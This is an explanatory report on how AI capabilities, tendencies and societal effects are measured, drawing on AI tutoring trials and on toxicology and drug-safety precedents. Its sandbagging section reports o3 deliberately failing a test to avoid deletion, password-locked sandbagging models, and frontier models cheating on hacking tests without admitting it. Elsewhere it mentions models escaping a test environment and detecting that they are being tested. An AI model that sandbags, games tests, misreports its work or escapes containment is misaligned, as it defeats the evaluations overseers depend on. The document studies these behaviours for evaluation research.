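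On six existing benchmarks not designed around tendencies, the bands added almost nothing when the predictor already had data from other questions in the same benchmark. When it had no data from the benchmark, combining both kinds of label raised accuracy by only 0.019 on average over ability labels alone, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. The added information came from labels on the questions, not from the tendencies measured in the easy tasks, so the result supports the labeling scheme more directly than it supports the idea that a tendency measured in one test will predict behavior in another.

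### Twenty-eight tendencies

Some of the same researchers have since extended the method. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides scoring guides and 8,376 multiple-choice items for 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, the five standard personality traits, cooperativeness, need for power and Machiavellianism. A shared battery would let researchers compare models on the same scales instead of inventing a new test for each study.

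The battery has not yet produced an estimate for any model. One language model wrote the items, each with an intended band, and another judged the bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly at both ends for 30.5 percent of items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2 percent. The exact-match rate was 62.1 percent for cooperativeness but only 6.2 percent for psychopathy. Romero and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about the right bands, so even perfect agreement would show only that the materials are consistent. None of the 28 scales directly covers sabotage or resistance to oversight. The model being tested also only says what it would choose and is given nothing to do, so its answers may not match its actions.

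### When a tendency spoils the ability score

A finding about capability also depends on the model's tendencies. A test score measures capability only if the model was trying, and a model inclined to sandbag was not. Suppose a model can answer 90 percent of the questions on a weapons test and deliberately fails 60 percent of those. It scores 36 percent, the same as an honest model that knows 36 percent of the answers. As with the data thieves, we can't determine both the model's capability and its tendency to sandbag from the score alone.

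*Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but then submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

Cheating inflates scores instead. The AI Security Institute found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its hacking tests, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. If all of GPT-5.4's cheating runs had counted as successes and would otherwise have failed, its success rate would have been about 14 percentage points too high.

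Researchers have tried to detect sandbagging from the answers alone, using a method from neuropsychology. A patient who has really lost a memory will score about as well as chance on a two-choice test, so a patient who scores much worse must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models instructed to do badly. The models favored particular positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. If the correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always picks the first of four options scores about 25 percent, the same as a model that doesn't know the answers and guesses.

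*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which a red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3. Two were sandbaggers, locked so that they did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password provided the capability baseline by letting the researchers prove that the hidden ability was there. The other three performed normally but were given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin flips would have gotten two or three right on average. It wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

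The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. Training on a different kind of task did not work, so testers need at least one correct answer of the right kind. Training sometimes improved the innocent models too, so a jump in the score did not prove sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The method is still useful for finding out what a model can do, where recovering the ability matters more than identifying the sandbagger, but it failed to show whether a model was deceptive. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

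A newer method may relax that last requirement. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) adjusts one direction in a model's internal activity until it matches an honest reference. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores. A direction found with grade-school science questions also released hazardous knowledge the model had been withholding, so testers might not need dangerous examples. However, the direction depends on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning produced the sandbagging, and with a real model, testers would not know which direction to look for.

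Testers can also measure the inclination to sandbag directly. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means scoring below one's ability, which may be unknown. Its test therefore compares each model's scores on data-analysis questions with and without a note. The note warns that the model has already gotten ten right and that any model with more than ten will lose some of its capabilities. If the score drops only with the note, lack of ability cannot be the reason. The instructions in this experiment also told the model to underperform covertly, so the drop shows that the test can detect sandbagging. It does not show how often models sandbag without being told to.

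### Moving money from one to the other

Capability evaluations are more useful when propensity evaluations are good, and vice versa. Suppose a developer knows how often its model attempts theft to within 10 percent, but knows how often an attempt succeeds only to within a factor of ten. Its estimate of completed thefts is then uncertain by about a factor of ten, and measuring attempts more precisely won't change that. The developer should spend its next dollar on measuring ability, even if ability already receives most of the budget. If the uncertainties were reversed, it should spend that dollar on measuring the tendency.

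Capability and tendency results help interpret each other, which weakens any argument for moving the whole budget from one to the other. Spending the entire capability-testing budget on tendencies would produce many more misbehavior rates but remove the baseline needed to interpret them, especially across model generations. Measuring only abilities until they become dangerous would mean relying on scores that a model could falsify by deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. A developer can still argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, but once models can sandbag, the evidence for that inability depends partly on evidence about their tendencies.

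Capability and tendency evaluations complement each other, but they don't need equal shares of effort, and large shifts at the margin are still possible. A capability baseline has to cover only the behavior in question, and it can cost little when the answer is obvious. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy test network in every attempt, so testers don't need another large hacking test to rule out incompetence as the reason for a lack of break-ins on simpler networks. Testers can also reduce the competition for money by logging attempts and completions in the same runs. The extra column costs little, and it would have been enough to show that Model A tries four times as often as Model B.

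## How can AI's effects on society be measured?

Measuring AI's effects on society requires data about people: what they use AI for, what they report about it, and how their grades, jobs or health change. A log of a model's attempts and completions shows only what the model did. The main sources of data about people, listed roughly from furthest from the outcome to closest, are usage records, surveys, incident reports, randomized trials and population statistics. Education offers some of the clearest examples, because schools already test their students and researchers published several large trials of AI tutors in 2026.

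### What users do and what they report

AI companies hold records of what people ask their models to do. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified a continuous sample of conversations with Claude by purpose and by what they produced. Personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent on weekends, when people turned more to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Such figures can be ready within weeks and cover far more people than a study could recruit.

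However, the logs don't cover what happens after a conversation ends. About 20 percent of coursework conversations produced an explanation and 21 percent produced a document or report, but the logs don't show whether the students learned anything. Anthropic estimates the value of a work task from the typical wage in the occupation that performs it, which doesn't show whether Claude did the task well.

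Linking AI usage to outcomes doesn't necessarily show that AI caused them. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI math tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle schoolers. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. But motivated students may both practice more and score higher, with or without AI, so the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference.

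Surveys can cover what happens outside conversations with an AI. Anthropic launched one in April 2026, linked the answers of about 9,700 users to their Claude usage, and published the first results in June. The people who delegated most to Claude expected AI to take on more of their tasks, yet were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Delegation may have improved their prospects, or confident people may delegate more. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample does not represent the general population. Computer and mathematical workers made up roughly 30 percent of it, compared with 4 percent of US employment, and it would not include workers who lost a job to AI and no longer use Claude.

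Employers can report some effects that workers cannot see. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A rejected applicant rarely knows that the company would have filled the job a year earlier. Still, interviews at 58 of Anthropic's own customers can't establish how common reduced hiring is.

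An incident report describes one harm or near miss in detail, sometimes within days. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, described the steps its models took to get out of a test environment. But incident reports don't measure the rate of harm. A rise from 40 to 80 reports in a year could mean that harm doubled, that the number of users doubled, or that people became more willing to report. Gradual harms mostly go unreported because they involve no particular event, as when a student slowly loses the ability to write.

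### Three trials of AI tutors

Random assignment, as in the uplift trials, can separate the effect of AI from the motivation of the people who choose to use it. In three trials of AI tutors, researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms, grades or instructors, because it is hard to give students in the same class different lessons. They reported the results in standard deviations, which makes results from tests with different scales comparable.

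| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 junior secondary schools | Remedial math students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates at one university |
| Units assigned | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors |
| Period | Nine weeks in late 2025 | Two school years, 2024–26 | Fall semester of 2025 |
| Tutor | Guided Learning in Google's Gemini | Khanmigo, alongside Khan Academy exercises | An assistant built on GPT-4o and course materials |
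| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Outcome | Math test by an outside firm | The district's math test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Teachers in both groups received the same training, and those in the treatment group then used Gemini in half of their math lessons. In those lessons, they introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and ended with a class discussion. The gain would move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, but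 it registered its analysis plan in advance, and the firm that scored the tests did not know which students had used Gemini.

The Tennessee trial tested an AI tutor, Khanmigo, that students could choose not to use. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that treated students practiced on Khan Academy for about 30 extra minutes a week, with Khanmigo one click away. Control students had their usual remedial lessons, often with other math software. The gains were about as large as earlier estimates for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. Because no group in the trial received Khan Academy alone, Oreopoulos and Low can't rule out some contribution from Khanmigo, but the gains can be explained without it.

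Students leave the remedial program when their scores improve, and 40 percent of the sample had left by the last term. If the tutor helped, comparing only the students who remained would have dropped those it helped most from the treated group and understated its effect. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept everyone in the analysis. This dilutes the average, and they estimate that a full year of active participation had an effect of 0.14 standard deviations.

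*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the results of the Maryland trial. Half the instructors got an AI assistant for their course websites, and the other half taught the same or similar courses without it. Grades fell, and participation in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Estimated grade losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college. According to Barshay, the university's provost asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

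### Why ability did not predict the results

Such large differences between the results would have been hard to predict from tests of the models. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors on questions from the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. In the studies that Oreopoulos and Low review, human tutoring raises achievement by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on average. Somebody who combined the two findings might have forecast a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations in Tennessee, around four times the actual gain.

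The forecast would have failed because it assumes that students use the tutor. In Tennessee, 96 percent of students tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it in only 17 percent of practice sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way." In Sierra Leone, where the teacher built the tutor into the lesson, classes averaged about 15 hours of use, more than Google had requested.

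As a rough approximation,

average effect = (share who use it × effect on each user) + effect on everyone through changes in the course

Tests of a model's ability mainly help predict its effect on each user, and even that effect depends on the user. In Sierra Leone, the benefit to students grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prior math skill. With the same models, a student one standard deviation above average in math would therefore gain about 0.45 standard deviations, while a student one standard deviation below average would gain about 0.06.

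The tutor's tendencies also affect the result, but they don't determine it either. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave tutor-style guidance avoided this harm. A test of whether the tutor hands out answers would have distinguished these two versions, but not the tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee, which both mostly asked guiding questions.

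### A harm that is hard to attribute

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access to the AI assistant in the Maryland trial ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. The trial appears to show that the assistant harmed its users, but so little use can't plausibly explain the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations. If it did, each user would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations, enough to drop an average student to the 3rd percentile.

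The harm could have reached non-users if instructors taught differently once an assistant was available, for instance by answering fewer questions themselves. Chance could also explain much of the result. Students of one instructor share a grader and a syllabus, so they aren't independent observations. With m students per instructor, and a fraction ρ of the variation in grades lying between instructors, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is about 79, so if ρ were 0.1, an invented but reasonable value, the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones.

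The overall estimate is also not statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that merely offering this assistant did not raise grades, and weaker evidence that it lowered them. We can learn little from it about AI tutoring, since only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering them directly. The outcome was better where instructors designed their own uses of AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams.

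Emotional dependence and delusions are even harder to attribute to AI. People may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which came first. Researchers can't ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to use a product they expect to raise that risk, and a trial of ordinary users would probably be too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a chatbot triggered a delusional episode in one user in 10,000 each year. A year-long trial with 1,000 users would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no episodes, while a product with 100 million users would cause 10,000 episodes a year.

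### Changes in whole populations

Population statistics, such as employment figures, death records or a university's grades, cover people whether or not they use AI, so they can capture effects that a trial misses. If a chatbot improves job applications, its users will get more interviews in a trial, but they may be taking those interviews from other applicants, leaving total employment unchanged.

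These records rarely say who used AI, so researchers need another way to identify exposure. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, used the assignments that courses had set before ChatGPT appeared. The study followed 319 courses over eight fall semesters and treated those with more writing and coding, which AI does well, as more exposed. A comparison of this kind usually takes the form

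effect = (change in exposed courses) − (change in less exposed courses)

If the share of A grades rose by 15 percentage points in essay courses and by 3 in laboratory courses, the estimated effect of AI would be 12 percentage points. This assumes that without AI the share would have changed equally in both kinds of course. The estimate will be too low if AI has also raised grades in the laboratory courses.

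According to The Decoder, Chirikov found that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, to about 30 percent above its 2022 level, and that the increase came from homework rather than exams. The students had probably handed in AI's work instead of learning more. A university that judged AI by its grade records would thus have mistaken less informative grades for better education. The same problem can affect trials that use course grades, including Maryland's, but a supervised exam largely avoids it. The paper appeared in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

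### Changing models, vanishing comparison groups and private data

By the time a field study is finished, the product has often changed. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the trial in Sierra Leone. Because the trial had a single test at the end, nobody can tell how much each model contributed. Google allowed the change deliberately, because ordinary classrooms would also get the new version. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists December 10, 2025 as the end of data collection, and the report followed in May. The Tennessee study took two school years to produce results, and Khan Academy redesigned the tutor soon afterward.

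An old result can still be useful if something other than the model limited the effect. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, and students messaged it no more often than before. A more capable model might not have changed that either. Results about a model's errors go out of date much faster.

Comparison groups also become harder to find as AI spreads. Students who aren't given a university's AI assistant can still use a public chatbot. Suppose that 80 percent of the treated group in a trial and 60 percent of the control group use AI, and that using it lowers a student's exam score by 0.5 standard deviations. The treated group's average score will be only 0.1 standard deviations lower than the control group's, because their rates of use differ by only 20 percentage points. Researchers could restore part of the contrast by encouraging some people to stop using AI, but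 those who agree may be the ones who depend on it least.

Access to data is a separate obstacle. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold the data on real use. Outsiders can rely on analyses that the companies choose to publish, or study public collections of chats that skew toward casual use. In a pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's use, while Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results. This lets outsiders study a wider range of questions, but they still have to connect aggregate usage to what happened to people. Oreopoulos and Low could connect usage to outcomes because Khan Academy shared message records and the school district supplied test scores. Without the messages, they could have reported a small gain but not that students had barely used the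 tutor.

### Harms that field measurement finds too late

Waiting for field evidence is tolerable when a harm is gradual and reversible. For example, a university can withdraw an AI tutor that lowers grades. Waiting is a poor policy when the first clear evidence could be a disaster, such as a pandemic started with an AI-designed pathogen, a cyberattack that disables hospitals or power supplies across a country, or an AI system that escapes human control and cannot be shut down.

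Years without a disaster would provide little reassurance. If the chance of a disaster were 1 percent a year, there would be about a 90 percent chance of going a decade without one.

Field evidence gives more warning for some of these harms than for others. Cyberattacks vary in size, so a rise in small AI-assisted break-ins could prompt defenders to act before a large one. Attempts to build a biological weapon are rare and secret, and there may be no smaller outbreaks to count first. Near misses can reveal a loss of control if the system is caught, but a system that hides its actions well would leave few to report.

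Some slow harms also become hard to undo before anyone has measured them convincingly. If doctors or programmers lose the skills needed to check AI's work, their results may look fine as long as the AI performs well. The loss would show when the AI failed, and training replacements could take years. Periodic tests of people working without AI could detect the loss earlier, provided the tests begin while enough people still have the skills to set a baseline.

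## What can toxicology and drug safety teach about the division?

Regulators of chemicals and medicines have long divided their effort between laboratory tests, which give early warning, and evidence from the population, which comes late but concerns actual illness. Toxicology is the closest precedent for one kind of measurement advancing faster than another. Automation made it cheap to screen thousands of chemicals for possible hazards while people's intake of most of them was still unknown. In drug safety, more than 80 million people took the painkiller rofecoxib before its manufacturer withdrew it over heart attacks and strokes.

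### Hazard, dose and exposure

After disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) divided the assessment of a chemical's risk into four steps:

1. Hazard identification determines whether the chemical causes a particular illness.
2. Dose-response assessment determines how the chance of illness changes with the amount of exposure.
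3. Exposure assessment determines how much of the chemical reaches people, before or after any controls.
4. Risk characterization combines these results into an estimate of the risk and its uncertainty.

Choosing what to do about a risk is a separate task, called risk management, in which officials also weigh costs and politics. The council wanted agencies to keep the two tasks distinct but opposed giving them to different organizations. It saw the basic problem as a lack of data, which reorganization would not fix.

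Aflatoxin, a poison that mold produces in maize and peanuts, shows why exposure matters as much as hazard. It causes liver cancer, and it is about 30 times as potent in people with chronic hepatitis B. Liu and Wu (2010), in *Global Burden of Aflatoxin-Induced Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, took aflatoxin through all four steps, using the formula

yearly cancers per 100,000 people = potency × daily intake

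| Group | Potency | Daily intake (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | Yearly cancers per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with hepatitis B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Nigerians without hepatitis B | 0.01 | 139–227 | 1.39–2.27 |
| Nigerians with hepatitis B | 0.30 | 139–227 | 41.7–68.1 |

Aflatoxin is much more potent in the infected Americans than in the uninfected Nigerians, but the Americans' exposure is tiny. The Nigerians take in more than 500 times as much, so their risk is about 18 to 29 times as high. A regulator who ranked the two groups by potency alone would protect the lower-risk Americans first.

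The formula assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is safe, which is the traditional assumption for carcinogens. Even with this simplification, Liu and Wu's estimate of the worldwide toll ranged from 25,200 to 155,000 cancers a year, because potency, hepatitis rates and exposure were all uncertain.

### When hazard screening became cheap

Testing a chemical on animals is slow and expensive. *The Toxicity Data Landscape for Environmental Chemicals* lists 9,912 chemicals that most needed evaluation, of which only about a quarter had detailed toxicity data. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched ToxCast, which runs automated tests on cells and proteins to look for biological changes that might lead to illness. According to the EPA's *Generating ToxCast Data*, the program began with 310 chemicals, mostly pesticides, grew to about 1,800 in its second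 phase, and passed 4,500 after a third phase began in 2014. By 2018 the tests covered more than 700 biological measurements (EPA, *Downloadable Computational Toxicology Data*, 2018). A change in a cell is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the chemical makes people ill.

Exposure data lagged far behind toxicity data. Of roughly 100,000 chemicals with at least some toxicity information, fewer than one in five also had exposure information, and for most of those it was as crude as the quantity produced. Scientists had measured concentrations in water for about 1,150 chemicals, and in soil and air for fewer. They had mostly measured chemicals they already suspected, so an unsuspected one could reach many people unnoticed. Planning for exposure research also lagged. The National Academy of Sciences' *Using 21st Century Science for Risk-related evaluations* (2017) dates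 the strategy for automated toxicity testing to 2007 and its counterpart for exposure to 2012.

The EPA responded by accepting rougher exposure estimates for many more chemicals. Its most detailed exposure model had covered fewer than ten chemicals in 15 years, according to Egeghy, Sheldon and colleagues (2015) in *Computational Exposure Science*. A simplified version covered 15 chemicals at first, 330 a year later, and 2,500 after the agency added databases of household product ingredients. Egeghy and colleagues concede that such estimates are much more uncertain, and recommend using them to decide where careful measurement is worth the expense.

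Ring, Arnot and colleagues (2019) extended this to 479,926 chemicals in *Consensus Modeling of Median Chemical Intake for the U.S. Population*. They predicted typical US intake by combining 13 predictors of exposure, each weighted by how well it matched measurements from people's bodies for 114 chemicals. For 99 percent of the 479,926, they were 95 percent confident that the median person takes in less than one microgram per kilogram of body weight a day.

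These rough figures let toxicologists rank chemicals by the ratio of the dose that might cause harm to the dose people receive. To be cautious, they use the low end of the estimated harmful dose and the high end of the estimated exposure. For many chemicals the ratio exceeds one million, so even if the exposure estimate were a thousand times too low, the ratio would still exceed one thousand. But the method is weak in that it extrapolates from each measured chemical to about 4,200 others, and a median can fail to reflect a small group, such as factory workers, whose intake is far higher.

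Faster screening has not closed the gap either. More than 42,000 chemicals are in use in the United States, and *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public's health* argues that regulators have never evaluated the great majority of them for exposure, hazard or risk.

### From animals to 80 million patients

Medicines go through a longer sequence of tests than most chemicals. Laboratory and animal studies look for toxic effects and help set a safe starting dose. Phase 1 trials then give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for benefits and side effects in up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands. After approval, regulators and manufacturers keep watching for harm. At each stage more people take the drug, but only after the previous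 stage has found no unacceptable danger. Even a large trial can miss rare harms, since a harm that appears in none of 3,000 patients could still affect one in a thousand.

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx from May 1999, went through this sequence. Merck developed it to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach and gut than older drugs. Its trials largely excluded people with heart disease, although many of its future users had it. In Western Australia in 2000, 68.8 percent of patients aged 65 and over who took arthritis medicines also took cardiovascular ones, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*.

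A warning came 13 months after launch from VIGOR, a Merck trial that compared rofecoxib with the older painkiller naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious gut damage, but 0.5 percent of its users had heart attacks (about 20 people), compared with 0.1 percent of naproxen users (about 4). The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The researchers favored the second explanation. Regulators added a warning to the label in April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*.

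The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial that did have a placebo group and was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevents bowel polyps. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* gives heart attack and stroke rates of 1.5 per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 0.78 with placebo, or about one extra case for every 140 people treated for a year. The difference became clear only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after launch.

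Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, estimate that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They multiplied the trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users. The estimate is probably too high, though even a tenth of it would be a disaster. Many people took the drug only briefly, and in the paper's own British data the risk rose only after three months of continuous use.

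### Voluntary reports and active surveillance

Drug regulators have traditionally relied on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects. These reports are cheap, cover a whole country, and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for. They work best when the harm is unusual. A doctor who sees sudden liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old will suspect a new medicine, but a heart attack in a 74-year-old with arthritis seems to need no special explanation. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported.

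Like reports of AI incidents, voluntary reports about drugs give counts, not rates. *A manufacturer-aware cross-system benchmark for pediatric pharmacovigilance signal concordance* points out that they don't include the number of people who took the drug. Collecting more reports doesn't solve this. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) analyzed more than 32 million reports in a public dashboard that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened in March 2026, but none of them shows how many people took a medicine and stayed well.

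Active surveillance starts from the records of everyone who took the drug. Congress called for such a system in 2007, and the FDA built Sentinel, which searches insurance claims and health records. The insurers and health systems that hold the data run the FDA's analysis on their own computers and send back only summary results. Because the records include people who came to no harm, analysts can calculate rates of harm and compare users of one drug with users of another.

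Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice data to test how soon records of this kind could have exposed rofecoxib's danger. They compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not, and checked which group was more often taking the drug at the time. This gave a clear signal after the drug had been on the market for three years. They also compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods. This gave a signal after two years, when the estimated risk was 3.94 times as high with the drug (95 percent confidence interval 1.88 to 8.25).

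There is some reason to doubt the two-year figure. Use of a new drug grows after launch, so patients are more likely to be taking it later than earlier, whether or not it harms them. This could cause a comparison of each patient with their own past to overstate the risk, especially in the first years. Over the full period, the second method put the increase in risk at 83 percent and the first at 18 percent. The team also knew which drug and which illness to examine, while a regulator in 2001 would have had to search many combinations and sort through false alarms. Two to three years is therefore an optimistic estimate of what active surveillance could have achieved, though it is still well short of five.

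*Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* directly compares the two approaches in Chinese hospitals. It reports that active monitoring found 160 reactions to cancer drugs, on average 6.5 days sooner, while voluntary reporting found 50. Most of the difference came from mild reactions, of which active monitoring found 95 and voluntary reporting found 15. For severe reactions, the counts were 20 and 15. Voluntary reporting therefore did fairly well on the reactions that mattered most, at least in hospitals where staff were already watching patients closely.

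Records can also mislead. *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. Studies of women who chose the therapy suggested that it did not harm the heart, but large randomized trials later found more cardiovascular events. A signal from records is often a reason to run a trial, or at least to look at trials already under way.

### What corresponds to what

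Several groups have applied these ideas to AI. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) recommends learning from the staged testing of drugs and the monitoring that follows approval. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) splits AI risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, where response means the measures already in place to reduce the risk. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

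| Chemicals and drugs | AI |
|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Capability evaluation |
| No separate counterpart | Propensity evaluation |
| Dose and response | Uplift trials and other trials with users |
| Exposure | Records of who uses a model, for what, and with what access |
| Surveillance after approval | Field-impact measurement |

The second row shows the most important difference for dividing effort. Aflatoxin has no tendency apart from its chemistry, so its potency already includes how often it does harm for a given dose and state of the person's liver. But a model's ability to write malware does not determine how often it will do so. Toxicology therefore supports devoting effort to exposure as well as hazard, but gives no guidance on how much to devote to tendencies.

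Hazard and exposure are also less independent for AI than for a toxin like aflatoxin, which does not become more common because it is poisonous. The more useful a model is to criminals, the harder they will try to get access to it, and a model that escapes its test environment has increased its own exposure. Multiplying separate measurements of hazard and exposure could therefore underestimate the risk.

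### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug doses are measured in milligrams, though how a dose is divided may also matter. In six trials of celecoxib, a drug from the same family as rofecoxib, the estimated cardiovascular risk was 1.1 times that of placebo at 400 mg once a day, 1.8 times at 200 mg twice a day, and 3.1 times at 400 mg twice a day. The first two groups took the same daily total, and chance could explain the difference between them. AI use has no comparable unit. A person may spend an hour with a chatbot practicing algebra or having a delusion encouraged, and an agent may do less damage by generating ten million words than by running one command. Researchers can still look for a dose-response relation within a single narrow use, such as hours of tutoring in one course.

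The way people use AI also changes over time. Most patients roughly follow the purpose and dose on a drug's label, but AI users invent new purposes, connect new tools and share jailbreaks.

An AI model rarely stays the same for long. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants often compared AI with medicines. It warns that updates, retraining and changes in the clinic can alter an AI system during its use, but adds that researchers can still study the system's causal effects. New versions now arrive every few months. If a harm took as long to detect as rofecoxib's did, even in the hopeful reconstruction, several later versions would have replaced the one that caused it. Evidence about a whole family of products would stay useful for longer. Rofecoxib's withdrawal, for example, prompted research on related painkillers. Researchers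 could study features that persist across versions, such as whether a companion chatbot remembers its users or whether a tutor gives direct answers.

Finally, an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Drug researchers hide who received the placebo so that patients' expectations don't distort the result. AI evaluators would have to hide the test from the model itself, and with recent models they often can't. Laboratory tests of a model's tendencies are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than laboratory tests of a drug's chemistry, which is a reason to put more weight on monitoring after release than drug regulators do.

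### Lessons that survive

Like the EPA, which did not wait for detailed exposure studies of every chemical, AI evaluators can start without a full field study of every use. A company could classify a random sample of conversations, estimate how many people rely on its model for medical advice or companionship, and check a few of those estimates with careful studies. Companies are better placed to do this than the EPA was, because they already hold the records. Ranking uses by these estimates suits harms that grow roughly in proportion to use. It would be dangerous for biological weapons, because a single successful user could cause a catastrophe even if only a tiny share of conversations involved them.

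Rofecoxib is a strong argument against relying on incident reports to detect common harms. Loneliness, poor grades and bad medical decisions all existed before chatbots, so few people will report them as AI incidents, just as few doctors reported heart attacks in elderly patients. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) similarly considers monitoring based on user complaints unlikely to be sufficient by itself for generative AI in medicine. It also warns that monitoring may be limited when different organizations hold data separately. In Sentinel, insurers answer the FDA's questions without handing over patients' records, which suggests a way around this problem. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers works similarly, but somebody would still have to link usage to health or school records.

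VIGOR had no placebo group, and a trial that only compares a new chatbot with an old one has the same defect. If users of the new one end up lonelier, it may have harmed them, or the old one may have helped. Only a group without a chatbot could show which, and such groups are getting harder to find. Researchers who want one therefore need to recruit it early, before they have any particular reason for alarm. They should also include the people most likely to be harmed, with suitable protection, because rofecoxib's trials were least informative about the patients with the weakest hearts.

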